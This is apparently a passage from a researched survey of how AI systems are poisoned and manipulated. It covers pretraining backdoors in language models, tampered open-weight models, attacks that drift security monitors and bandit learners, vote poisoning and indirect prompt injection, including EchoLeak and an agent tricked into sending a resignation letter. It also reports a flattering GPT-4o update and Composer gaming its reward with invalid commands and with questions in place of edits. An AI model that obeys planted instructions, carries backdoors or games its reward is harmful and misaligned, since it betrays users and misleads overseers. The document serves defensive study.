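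A news report on the experiment, *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, adds that 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened a backdoor planted with 250 bad examples, and that 2,000 almost removed it. The report concludes that normal safety training might do the same. That seems too optimistic, because the corrective examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot write such examples.

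Zhang and colleagues had already tested whether backdoors survive post-training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models further on clean example answers and clean human preferences. The gibberish backdoor survived, and some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions also survived, and it worked better in models with more than a billion weights than in the smallest one. A third backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because safety training removed it. Souly and colleagues succeeded with a similar aim in fine-tuning, when the model could already hold a conversation.

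Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poisoned text in the gibberish attack and found that the attack still survived at 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens. This is a little more than twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document experiment. The result makes it plausible, though it does not show, that a gibberish attack as small as the one in that experiment would also survive.

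*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) provides the best evidence about planted actions that could do real damage. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. All training after pretraining used clean data. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the backdoor can serve new purposes long after training.

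The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about routine maintenance. With file paths as the trigger and 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time in the largest model when the documents were prose, but only 3.2% when they were imitation conversations. The researchers suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying a certain way, but contains nothing that would correct something the model has learned as a fact. Prose is also harder for a filter to recognise.

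These rates are higher than the chance of success on a single attempt, because the researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if the command appeared in any of them. The rate for the largest model fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4%. By my calculation, those documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250-document experiment.

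That amount was enough to make much larger models write gibberish, but here a more complicated behaviour was only weakly present after clean post-training.

### False claims that need no trigger

Poisoned text can also change a model's answers for all users. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences between competing products, such as two brands of printer, and false answers to factual comparisons. After clean post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers on questions that had not been in the poisoned text. This kind of attack needs no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the subject. It is also easier to discover, because any of those users may notice the wrong answer.

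Findings differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between pairs of companies, such as Citroen and Renault, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the smallest model chose the favoured company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model before instruction training, and 7.4 points more often afterwards. For the largest model, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by contrast, the success rate with file paths rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%.

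The form of the poisoned text cannot explain the difference, because imitation conversations also worked better in the larger agents, though poorly in all of them. The kind of behaviour planted might explain it. The web has plenty of honest text about Citroen and Renault, and a larger model may be better at returning to what that text says, but no honest text contradicts a planted rule about a trigger. This is a guess, and the two studies also differ in their measures and their later training. Neither study tested models with more than 4 billion weights.

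### Tampering with a finished model

In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear put a backdoor into an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and change. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at the software company Semgrep. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, puts the cost at under 100 dollars and the time at about an hour. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that she fine-tuned the model on ten malicious examples and that the backdoor allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the user's computer.

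Paxton-Fear ran the training herself, so this was tampering with a model in the sense used here, although news reports called it poisoning and malicious examples did play a part. Her ten examples therefore do not show that an attacker on the web could succeed with fewer than 250 documents. That attacker needs a crawler to collect the pages, filters to let them through and later training to leave the result intact, whereas someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model chooses all the examples, does the final training and can check the result before releasing it.

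Poisoned web text harms a developer who trains on it and all users of the resulting model, whereas a tampered model harms only those who download that copy. The attacker might, for example, post it in a public repository under a plausible name. People who download models need to know who supplied the weights and whether anyone has changed them since, because careful selection of training data would not protect against this tampering.

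In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a similar demonstration on five open-weight models of different designs. Mada fine-tuned each with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes little compute to train, so that the model would insert malicious code when working on particular software projects. The models behaved normally on other work.

It is debatable how much such demonstrations reveal about real attacks. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that cheap fine-tuning is an unrealistic test because a model altered so crudely would be unlikely to reach production. This may be true of a large company that trains its own models, but it is less reassuring for a small firm that installs models from a repository without vetting them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*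 (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models.

### Laboratory results and deployed models

Researchers planted all the backdoors described above in models they had trained or altered for the purpose. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment came closest to a commercial product, but it changed a fine-tuned version of the model, not the one the public used. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had bought lapsed domains to poison two of the image collections, and found none. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that an outsider has planted a backdoor in a major deployed model through web text.

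The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists, since a model with an untriggered backdoor looks the same as a model without one. To learn more without waiting for an attacker, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones are still there when the model is ready for release.

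## Systems that keep learning from their users

Systems that keep learning from their users respond to an attack much sooner than language models trained on web text. An attacker who plants text on the web has to wait for a developer to collect it, train on it and release the new model, which can take months. If the text has no effect, the attacker may never learn why.

Online learning can mean updating the weights after every new example. With larger models, developers usually collect a batch of user data, train on it and then replace the old version. Engineers call this periodic retraining. In either case, the system may be part of a feedback loop, where its outputs affect the data it later learns from, as the shopping assistant's recommendations affect its reviews. The EU's AI Act uses "feedback loop" for biased outputs that influence a system's later inputs.

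Learning after release creates two risks that one-time training doesn't. First, an attacker can see the effect of one attempt before making the next. For example, a seller who posts ten false ratings of a kettle to influence a shopping assistant can ask it a week later to recommend a quiet kettle, and post more ratings if its answer hasn't changed. Second, the model changes after its developer has tested it, so the test results may no longer apply.

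### A baseline that drifts

Many security monitors learn what is normal and raise an alarm at anything well above it. Suppose the retailer's website has one that records how much data each visitor downloads in an hour, to catch programs that copy the whole catalogue. It accepts readings up to 10% above its baseline, and it moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards each accepted reading. The baseline starts at 100 megabytes. An attacker who downloads 110 moves it to 101, which raises the limit to 111.1. If every reading comes from the attacker and is exactly at the limit, the same thing happens at each step:

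new baseline = old baseline + 0.1 × (1.1 × old baseline − old baseline) = 1.01 × old baseline

The baseline doubles in about 70 steps, because 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2.01. The monitor now accepts a 200-megabyte download, which it would have rejected at the start, and it has not rejected any reading along the way.

An attacker rarely supplies every reading. Let *f* be the attacker's share, and suppose that every honest visitor downloads exactly 100 megabytes, which the monitor always accepts. The attacker's readings pull the baseline up, and the honest ones pull it back down, more strongly the further it has risen. On average it stops rising when the two pulls balance:

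highest baseline = 100 × (1 − *f*) / (1 − 1.1*f*)

| Attacker's share of the readings | Highest average baseline, in megabytes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 111 |
| 83% | about 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
| 91% or more | No limit |

An attacker who controls half of the readings raises the baseline by 11% on average, however long the attack lasts. To double the baseline, the attacker must control five in every six readings.

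Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved a general version of this result for monitors whose margin has a fixed width. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the readings, the average shift cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν) times the margin. An attacker who supplies half of the readings can therefore shift the baseline by at most one margin on average, here 10 megabytes. The shift in the example is slightly larger because its margin grows with the baseline.

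A monitor that averages all past readings is much harder to move, because each new reading counts for less than the one before. Kloft and Laskov show that an attacker who supplies all the new readings needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) of them to shift such an average by *D* margins, where *n* is the number of readings at the start. With ten initial readings and a fixed margin of 10 megabytes, moving the baseline from 100 to 200 megabytes takes about 220,000 readings. Under the rule that moves the baseline a tenth of the way each time, it takes 100. But a monitor that averages all past readings is also very slow to follow legitimate changes, such as a redesign that makes every page larger, and following such changes is the reason for learning online.

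The table also depends on the monitor accepting all honest readings. If the monitor also rejects readings more than 10% below the baseline, it starts rejecting honest readings once the baseline passes 111. An attacker who supplies more than half of the readings can push the baseline that high. From then on, the monitor learns only from the attacker, and each of the attacker's readings raises the baseline by 1%. Kloft and Laskov analyse one remedy, which is to stop the learning when the monitor raises too many false alarms.

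An attacker may need to control only a small share of the contributors when the target is rare. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) describes experiments on a monitor that learned from 247 real computers. The monitor counted how often one program started another, and flagged pairs that were rare although both programs were common, such as a word processor opening a command window. The computers sent their counts at regular intervals to a server, which combined them into a new shared model. The researchers acted as an attacker who controlled one computer and wanted a suspicious pair to look normal after the next update.

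Reporting extra launches of that pair worked about half the time when Kirichenko and colleagues used the exact number they had calculated, and every time when they added 20%. For some pairs, a few hundred or a few thousand false launches were enough, while the average computer reported about 91,000 launches of all kinds. In another attack, 9,047 false launches of unrelated pairs made the target look less unusual, and the change in the model could easily have passed for the natural change between updates. A third attempt needed 345,466 false launches and changed the model so much that they think an automatic check would catch it.

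### Learners that choose by trial and reward

Some systems learn by trying things out. An online shop might show one of several kettles at the top of a page, record whether the visitor buys it, and gradually favour the kettle with the best record. Researchers call such a program a bandit learner, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because it resembles a gambler looking for the machine that pays best. It observes the reward only for the option it chose, so in some rounds it has to try options that look worse, in case their poor records are bad luck. A common method, called ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. The chance of a random pick can shrink over time, for example to 1/*t* in round *t*.

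Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who can change each reward before it reaches the learner, and who wants the learner to choose a bad option almost every time. They defined the cost of the attack as the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. For a large number of rounds *T*, they proved that the attacker can succeed at a cost roughly proportional to

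(sum of the gaps) × ln *T*

where each gap is the amount by which another option is truly better than the bad one.

The total change the attacker must make to the rewards grows so slowly because the attacker lowers the rewards of the better options and doesn't alter those of the bad one. Once the better options' averages have fallen below that of the bad option, the learner returns to them only in its random picks, so the attacker has to act only in those rounds. The expected number of random picks over *T* rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*, which is about 10 for 10,000 rounds and only about 19 for 100 million. If the attacker instead raised the rewards of the bad option, the total change would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the learner would choose that option nearly every time.

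In one simulation with two options, the learner chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. The attacker changed only about six rewards. Jun and colleagues also attacked UCB, a method that gives a bonus to options it has seldom tried. Under attack, UCB chose the worse option in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 without the attack. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) later established the minimum change to rewards needed to attack UCB and described an attack that comes close to that minimum. It suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than methods that choose partly at random.

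The logarithm does not measure how much false feedback an attacker would need to manipulate a real shop. The attacker in the theorem sees every choice and every reward, and can change any reward by any amount. Someone with a hundred customer accounts cannot alter what other customers do, and the shop records only one for a purchase or zero for no purchase, so the attacker cannot enter a reward of minus fifty. Jun and colleagues write that limited or discrete rewards need a new analysis. Part of the mechanism probably still applies. If false feedback gives a good kettle a poor early record, the shop shows it less often and collects less of the honest feedback that would correct the record.

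### Tay and the spam filters

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that people could talk to on Twitter and two messaging services. According to CNN (2016), it picked up new language from these conversations, and in less than a day it was posting praise for Hitler and abuse about feminists. Some users had discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after "repeat after me", and others tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks.

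Microsoft called this a "coordinated attack" and said it had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. Peter Lee, the head of its research division, accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". PCWorld noted that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. A chatbot can repeat a phrase on command without learning anything, though many people believed that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated and used them later. Microsoft did not say which posts came from learning, so Tay is weaker evidence about poisoning than its fame suggests.

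Spam filters provide clearer evidence that attackers try to change what a system learns. In the 2008 experiment with spam full of ordinary words, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues needed to control only 1% of the training messages to attack the filter. They also found a way to make it block a specific email the victim was expecting.

Real spammers usually want the opposite, a filter that lets more through. Bursztein of Google reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly mark huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them succeeded.

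Bursztein recommends three safeguards:

- limit how much any one user or small group can contribute to the training data;
- run the new filter on the same traffic as the old one and compare the results;
- keep a fixed set of test messages that every new version must classify correctly.

Limiting how much each user can contribute reduces the attacker's share of the data, which can be decisive, as the drift example shows. Attackers respond by getting more accounts. Bursztein describes an active black market in accounts and attributes its growth largely to companies' limits on what each account can do.

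### One user's votes on a language model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could teach a chatbot false claims by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its answers. Such a user seems to have little influence, because they cannot write the answers and thousands of other people are also voting.

In one attack, the user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false statement whenever the model gives it. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to give the false statement again. The random choice matters because if the model never gave the false statement, the user could not upvote it, and if the model always gave it, an upvote would hardly change the weights.

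The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. The researchers trained it on 2,000 examples of feedback, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary ratings. Before training, the model picked one of the false claims, that a made-up animal existed, in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is it?" to each request. Unlike the attacker's requests, the test questions did not mention a random choice, so the effect had spread to ordinary requests. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

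With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. It was still 73% with only 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones. As in the experiment with 250 documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that ordinary votes are about other subjects and do little to cancel the attacker's.

But people rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, and the results for open questions were much weaker. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The attack worked better for insecure code. With only 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the programs the model wrote skipped a check on the identity of the website they connected to. Hillel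 and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact. If so, the attack is more dangerous for an assistant that writes code than for one that answers factual questions.

The training method also made a difference. The main results come from KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The researchers also tested DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. They describe its effect as comparable, but report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

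All of the feedback was simulated, and the votes were used for training without passing through any company's safeguards. A commercial service could discard most of one user's votes, or notice that they all concern the same subject. There appears to be no public report of anyone planting a false claim in a deployed chatbot this way. If somebody did, every user of the model would receive the altered answers, even though the attacker had used only a feature that the company offers to everyone.

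### Products that retrain on what users do

The fastest published example is a code editor called Cursor. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns each response into training data. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

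0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so training favours showing suggestions that users will accept more than a quarter of the time. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The three engineers called this unusual, because most other companies trained on fixed datasets or paid raters and released a new model every few months.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours.

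OpenAI updates its models more slowly, with five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between May 2024 and the spring of 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement about a faulty April 2025 update, says that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help shape its models. Microsoft now sells similar tools to businesses. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI continuous*, reports that customers of its Foundry platform can feed experts' ratings back into their AI agents and apply reinforcement learning to their own data.

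| Product | What it learns from | How often it changes | Published safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | None described |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | As often as every 5 hours | Test suites before each release, then monitoring |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Users' ratings, among other signals | Five major updates in about a year | Test sets, expert trials, safety tests and trials with a small group of users |
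| Agents built in Microsoft Foundry | Experts' ratings and company data | Up to each customer | Tests against a baseline and comparison with real-world results |

Investors expect more products of this kind. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) covers a start-up that raised the money in November.

These safeguards mainly check for general loss of quality, and those for ChatGPT missed one in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the faulty update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' ratings, which the company believes helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly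 off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It had no test for flattery, and asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to catch a fault that came partly from training on what users liked. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Nobody attacked ChatGPT in that case, and the company noticed the flattery within days because it affected so many conversations. A targeted attack would be harder to spot because it would affect fewer of them.

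Composer's problems also came from the reward, not from an attacker. The developers had discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it was never penalised for one. It therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The developers changed the reward after monitoring showed a steep fall in edits.

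Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to hide, because people who need working code will not put up with them. This is persuasive if the users are honest, but someone who wanted Composer to write insecure code would react favourably when it did. Neither of the Cursor posts describes a limit on each user's influence or a check for coordinated behaviour.

Frequent releases can also drift in the same way as the monitor's baseline. According to Dotson, each improvement in Foundry becomes the baseline for the next. If a company compares each new version only with the previous one, and allows its score on secure coding to fall by up to 1% each time, the score could halve after 70 releases even though every release passed. At one release every five hours, that would take about 15 days. Also comparing each version with a fixed standard would prevent this, but only for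 the abilities the standard measures.

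## Manipulating a system through the pages and memories it reads

Even if a system never trains on an attacker's text, the attacker can still manipulate it by writing part of its model's context, such as a fetched page or a stored note.

Suppose a seller wants the assistant to recommend a noisy kettle. The seller could publish a page that calls the kettle the quietest on the market and wait for the assistant to fetch it. Researchers call this retrieval poisoning, although no training takes place. In indirect prompt injection, the seller instead hides an instruction in the page telling the assistant to recommend the kettle whatever the customer asks for. In memory poisoning, the seller gets the assistant to store a note that affects later conversations, such as one saying that this customer trusts the seller's brand.

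False content misleads a model that is still answering the customer's question, whereas a hidden instruction gives the model a different task. In memory poisoning, the false fact or instruction is stored in the system's memory.

### False content that retrieval will find

In an early experiment called PoisonedRAG, researchers added a few malicious texts to the collection that a question-answering system searched, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answers to particular questions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) object in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that such experiments assumed the attacker had access to the collection. Outsiders usually can't add to a company's own files. They can publish a web page, but it has no effect unless a search returns it.

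Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov avoided that problem by adding text to pages that searches already return. They studied deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a report with sources. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses that three open-source agents retrieved were on sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and YouTube. The same few pages often came up for differently worded questions on a topic, so an attacker would not need to guess a user's wording.

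In one of their examples, a user asks an agent called Co-STORM for the best Mexican food near Austin, Texas. The agent runs several searches, and one result is a Reddit thread about eating in Austin. Co-STORM does not open the thread. It receives only the search result's snippet of about 25 words, to which the researchers have added a twelve-word recommendation of Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist. Co-STORM saves the snippet with text about real restaurants. The model then writes its report from these findings, calling Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and citing the Reddit thread. Without the added sentence, the report named only real restaurants.

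The agent did not malfunction. Its task was to collect recommendations from the web and report them with sources, and the planted sentence looked like any other diner's advice. The agent's report also overstated the support for that advice, because "highly recommended" implies more than a single anonymous comment.

The researchers posted nothing on Reddit. Their software altered the search results on the way to the agents. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, adding about 13 words to one page per topic. The overall success rate is the product of two others:

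share of reports naming the invented entity = share of runs that received the altered text × share of those runs that named the entity

| Agent | Received the altered text | Named the entity after receiving it | Named the entity overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

An attacker can raise the first rate by altering more pages. With three altered pages per topic, the overall rates rose to between 33% and 46%. The second rate varied with the topic. After receiving the text, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of reports and STORM in 100%, but they named an invented cryptocurrency in only 30% and 0% respectively. The researchers suspect that language models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

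All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these rates may be too high for current products. The researchers did not test the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google because that would have required publishing false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. They instead counted the commercial agents' citations and found that pages anyone can write to made up 12.1% of Google's and 0.4% of OpenAI's, which suggests that a developer's choice of sources matters a great deal.

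### Web content written to steer AI answers

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is marketers' term for writing web content for AI assistants to retrieve and repeat. In June 2026 the security company Lasso Security published research on using GEO to spread a false claim. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), an interview with the Lasso researcher Eliya Saban, reports that the company got an invented medical claim into AI answers by applying ordinary optimisation techniques to a normal-looking website with no hidden code or instructions. The success rate was as high as 98% in some cases. An invented claim may be easier to spread than most, because no other page contradicts it.

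Rewriting pages can help even established products, which have competing pages. *SafeGEO* (2026) reports that optimised seller pages made recommendation agents significantly more likely to recommend flawed products. Older search-ranking tricks work less well. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam. Text rewritten for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers.

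The most detailed evidence about real marketing comes from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*. They paid a Chinese GEO agency for two articles about a fictitious company, then used the accounts that published them to find others that behaved in a coordinated way, which led them to 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They analysed 1,985 of these accounts and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers, so the articles had almost no regular readers and depended on search engines and assistants to find them.

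Tang and colleagues then put buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that named the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a second round, on 14 of the network's clients, the answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68%.

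The study does not establish that the articles caused these mentions. In the first round, 59% of answers named the client when a cited page did, compared with 15% otherwise, which is consistent with the pages influencing the answers. But a popular brand would appear in more pages and more answers anyway, and clients with more articles did not get more mentions. The clearest case is a bicycle brand that the network promoted as the "king" in a ranking of one king and four queens. Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion, so an assistant can sometimes recognise this kind of content.

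Whether marketing of this kind is an attack is a separate question, but someone spreading a false medical claim could use the same methods.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A hidden instruction works when a model treats text in its input as a command. The standard fix for SQL injection works because the database parses the command before it processes the data, so data such as a customer's surname cannot become a command.

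A language model has no equivalent step. Special markers show where each part of the context begins, and post-training makes the model more likely to follow instructions from the retailer and the customer than instructions on a web page. But the markers are also tokens, and the model computes its next word from the whole context at once. Training can make the model very unlikely to obey instructions on a web page, but it can't guarantee this as a database's design does.

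A strict ban on following instructions in content would also make assistants much less useful. If a customer asks how to descale a kettle, the answer is a set of instructions on the manufacturer's page. An assistant that handles someone's email has to act on some of the requests in it. The model must therefore judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can try to mislead it. Experts interviewed in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) therefore called the risk "a feature not a bug". SuperAlign reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that the problem may never be fully solved within the model, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

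### When false input leads to leaked data

A hidden instruction can do more damage if the assistant has access to private information. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering the employee's question, the instructions could make it pass confidential material to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

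The outsider in EchoLeak could only send email and had no permission to read the company's files. Copilot had that permission, and the planted text made it use its access on the outsider's behalf. This failure of integrity led to a failure of confidentiality.

Agents that can act as well as read pose further risks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The test inbox contained an email with hidden instructions to resign on the user's behalf. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

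OpenAI found this attack with a language model that it had trained to attack the agent. The attacking model could try an idea in a simulator, see the private reasoning and response the agent would produce, and revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

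### Hidden text in résumés

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applications, which gives applicants a reason to tailor their résumés to the software. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that a computer can extract but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. A program first picked out text that was tiny, nearly invisible or otherwise suspicious, and a language model then judged whether someone had hidden it to influence screening. This method flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

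That figure could be too high or too low. Manual checks suggested that about 86% of the flags were correct, which would lower the share to roughly 0.9%. The researchers also inspected 100 résumés that had passed both this method and a second one, and found nothing hidden. But with a sample of only 100, as many as 3% of the passed résumés could still contain something hidden, so the true share could be several times higher.

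The researchers call all of these cases prompt injection, but most contained no command. In one of the two collections, the hidden text in 90.5% of the flagged résumés was only professional content, such as lists of skills. In the other, the figure was 95.7%. By my calculation, that leaves about 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or one in 1,400. Some of the hidden content may also have been true, such as a list of real skills that an applicant hid to match more keywords.

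One likely reason for the preference is that many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. A hidden skill can pass straight into the right field, while a command may be lost in the sorting. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites evidence that, for this reason, invented qualifications can work more reliably than commands. It also describes experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when few applicants used it and the candidates were similar in quality. The advantage disappeared when use became widespread.

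The practice is also older than screening by language models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found hidden skills and experience in résumés from 2019, when applicants were presumably writing for keyword searches. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of flagged résumés was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection encouraged applicants at first, and that fear of being caught later deterred some of them.

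### How often hidden instructions work against 2026 models

The leading models have become much harder to hijack since OpenAI's statement. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat in February 2026, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. With up to 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

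By August, Claude Opus 5 was doing far better on a newer benchmark. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the new benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, other tools and screen use. Anthropic retired the previous benchmark because its models had nearly perfect scores.

| Model | One attempt | Up to 15 attempts |
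|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, this result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in about 2% of those situations.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted hidden instructions less well than direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. These rates don't show whether Sol was weaker than Opus 5, because the two companies used different attacks. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four leading developers and found that the developers measured different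 things.

OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark.

An attack that rarely works can still be useful to attackers, because they can repeat it with little effort. An instruction on a page that works once in 500 readings would work about 2,000 times if agents read the page a million times. Real attackers may succeed less often than the testers, who chose strong attacks, or more often if they find an attack that the tests did not include.

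These rates are also a poor guide to how models handle false content, because the tests measure how often a model obeys a hidden instruction. A model that ignored every such instruction could still recommend Sol Azteca, because the planted sentence was the kind of evidence the user wanted the agent to find. To resist it, the agent would have to judge whether the evidence was true.

### Memory that carries an attack into later conversations

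A planted memory can affect later conversations even if the assistant never fetches the attacker's page again.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying this with buttons that offer to summarise a web page with AI. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. In 60 days of examining links in email traffic, the researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made software for adding such buttons is freely available.

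These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many customers received altered advice. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. Because the researchers looked only at links in email traffic, they would have missed buttons on websites that nobody had linked to by email.

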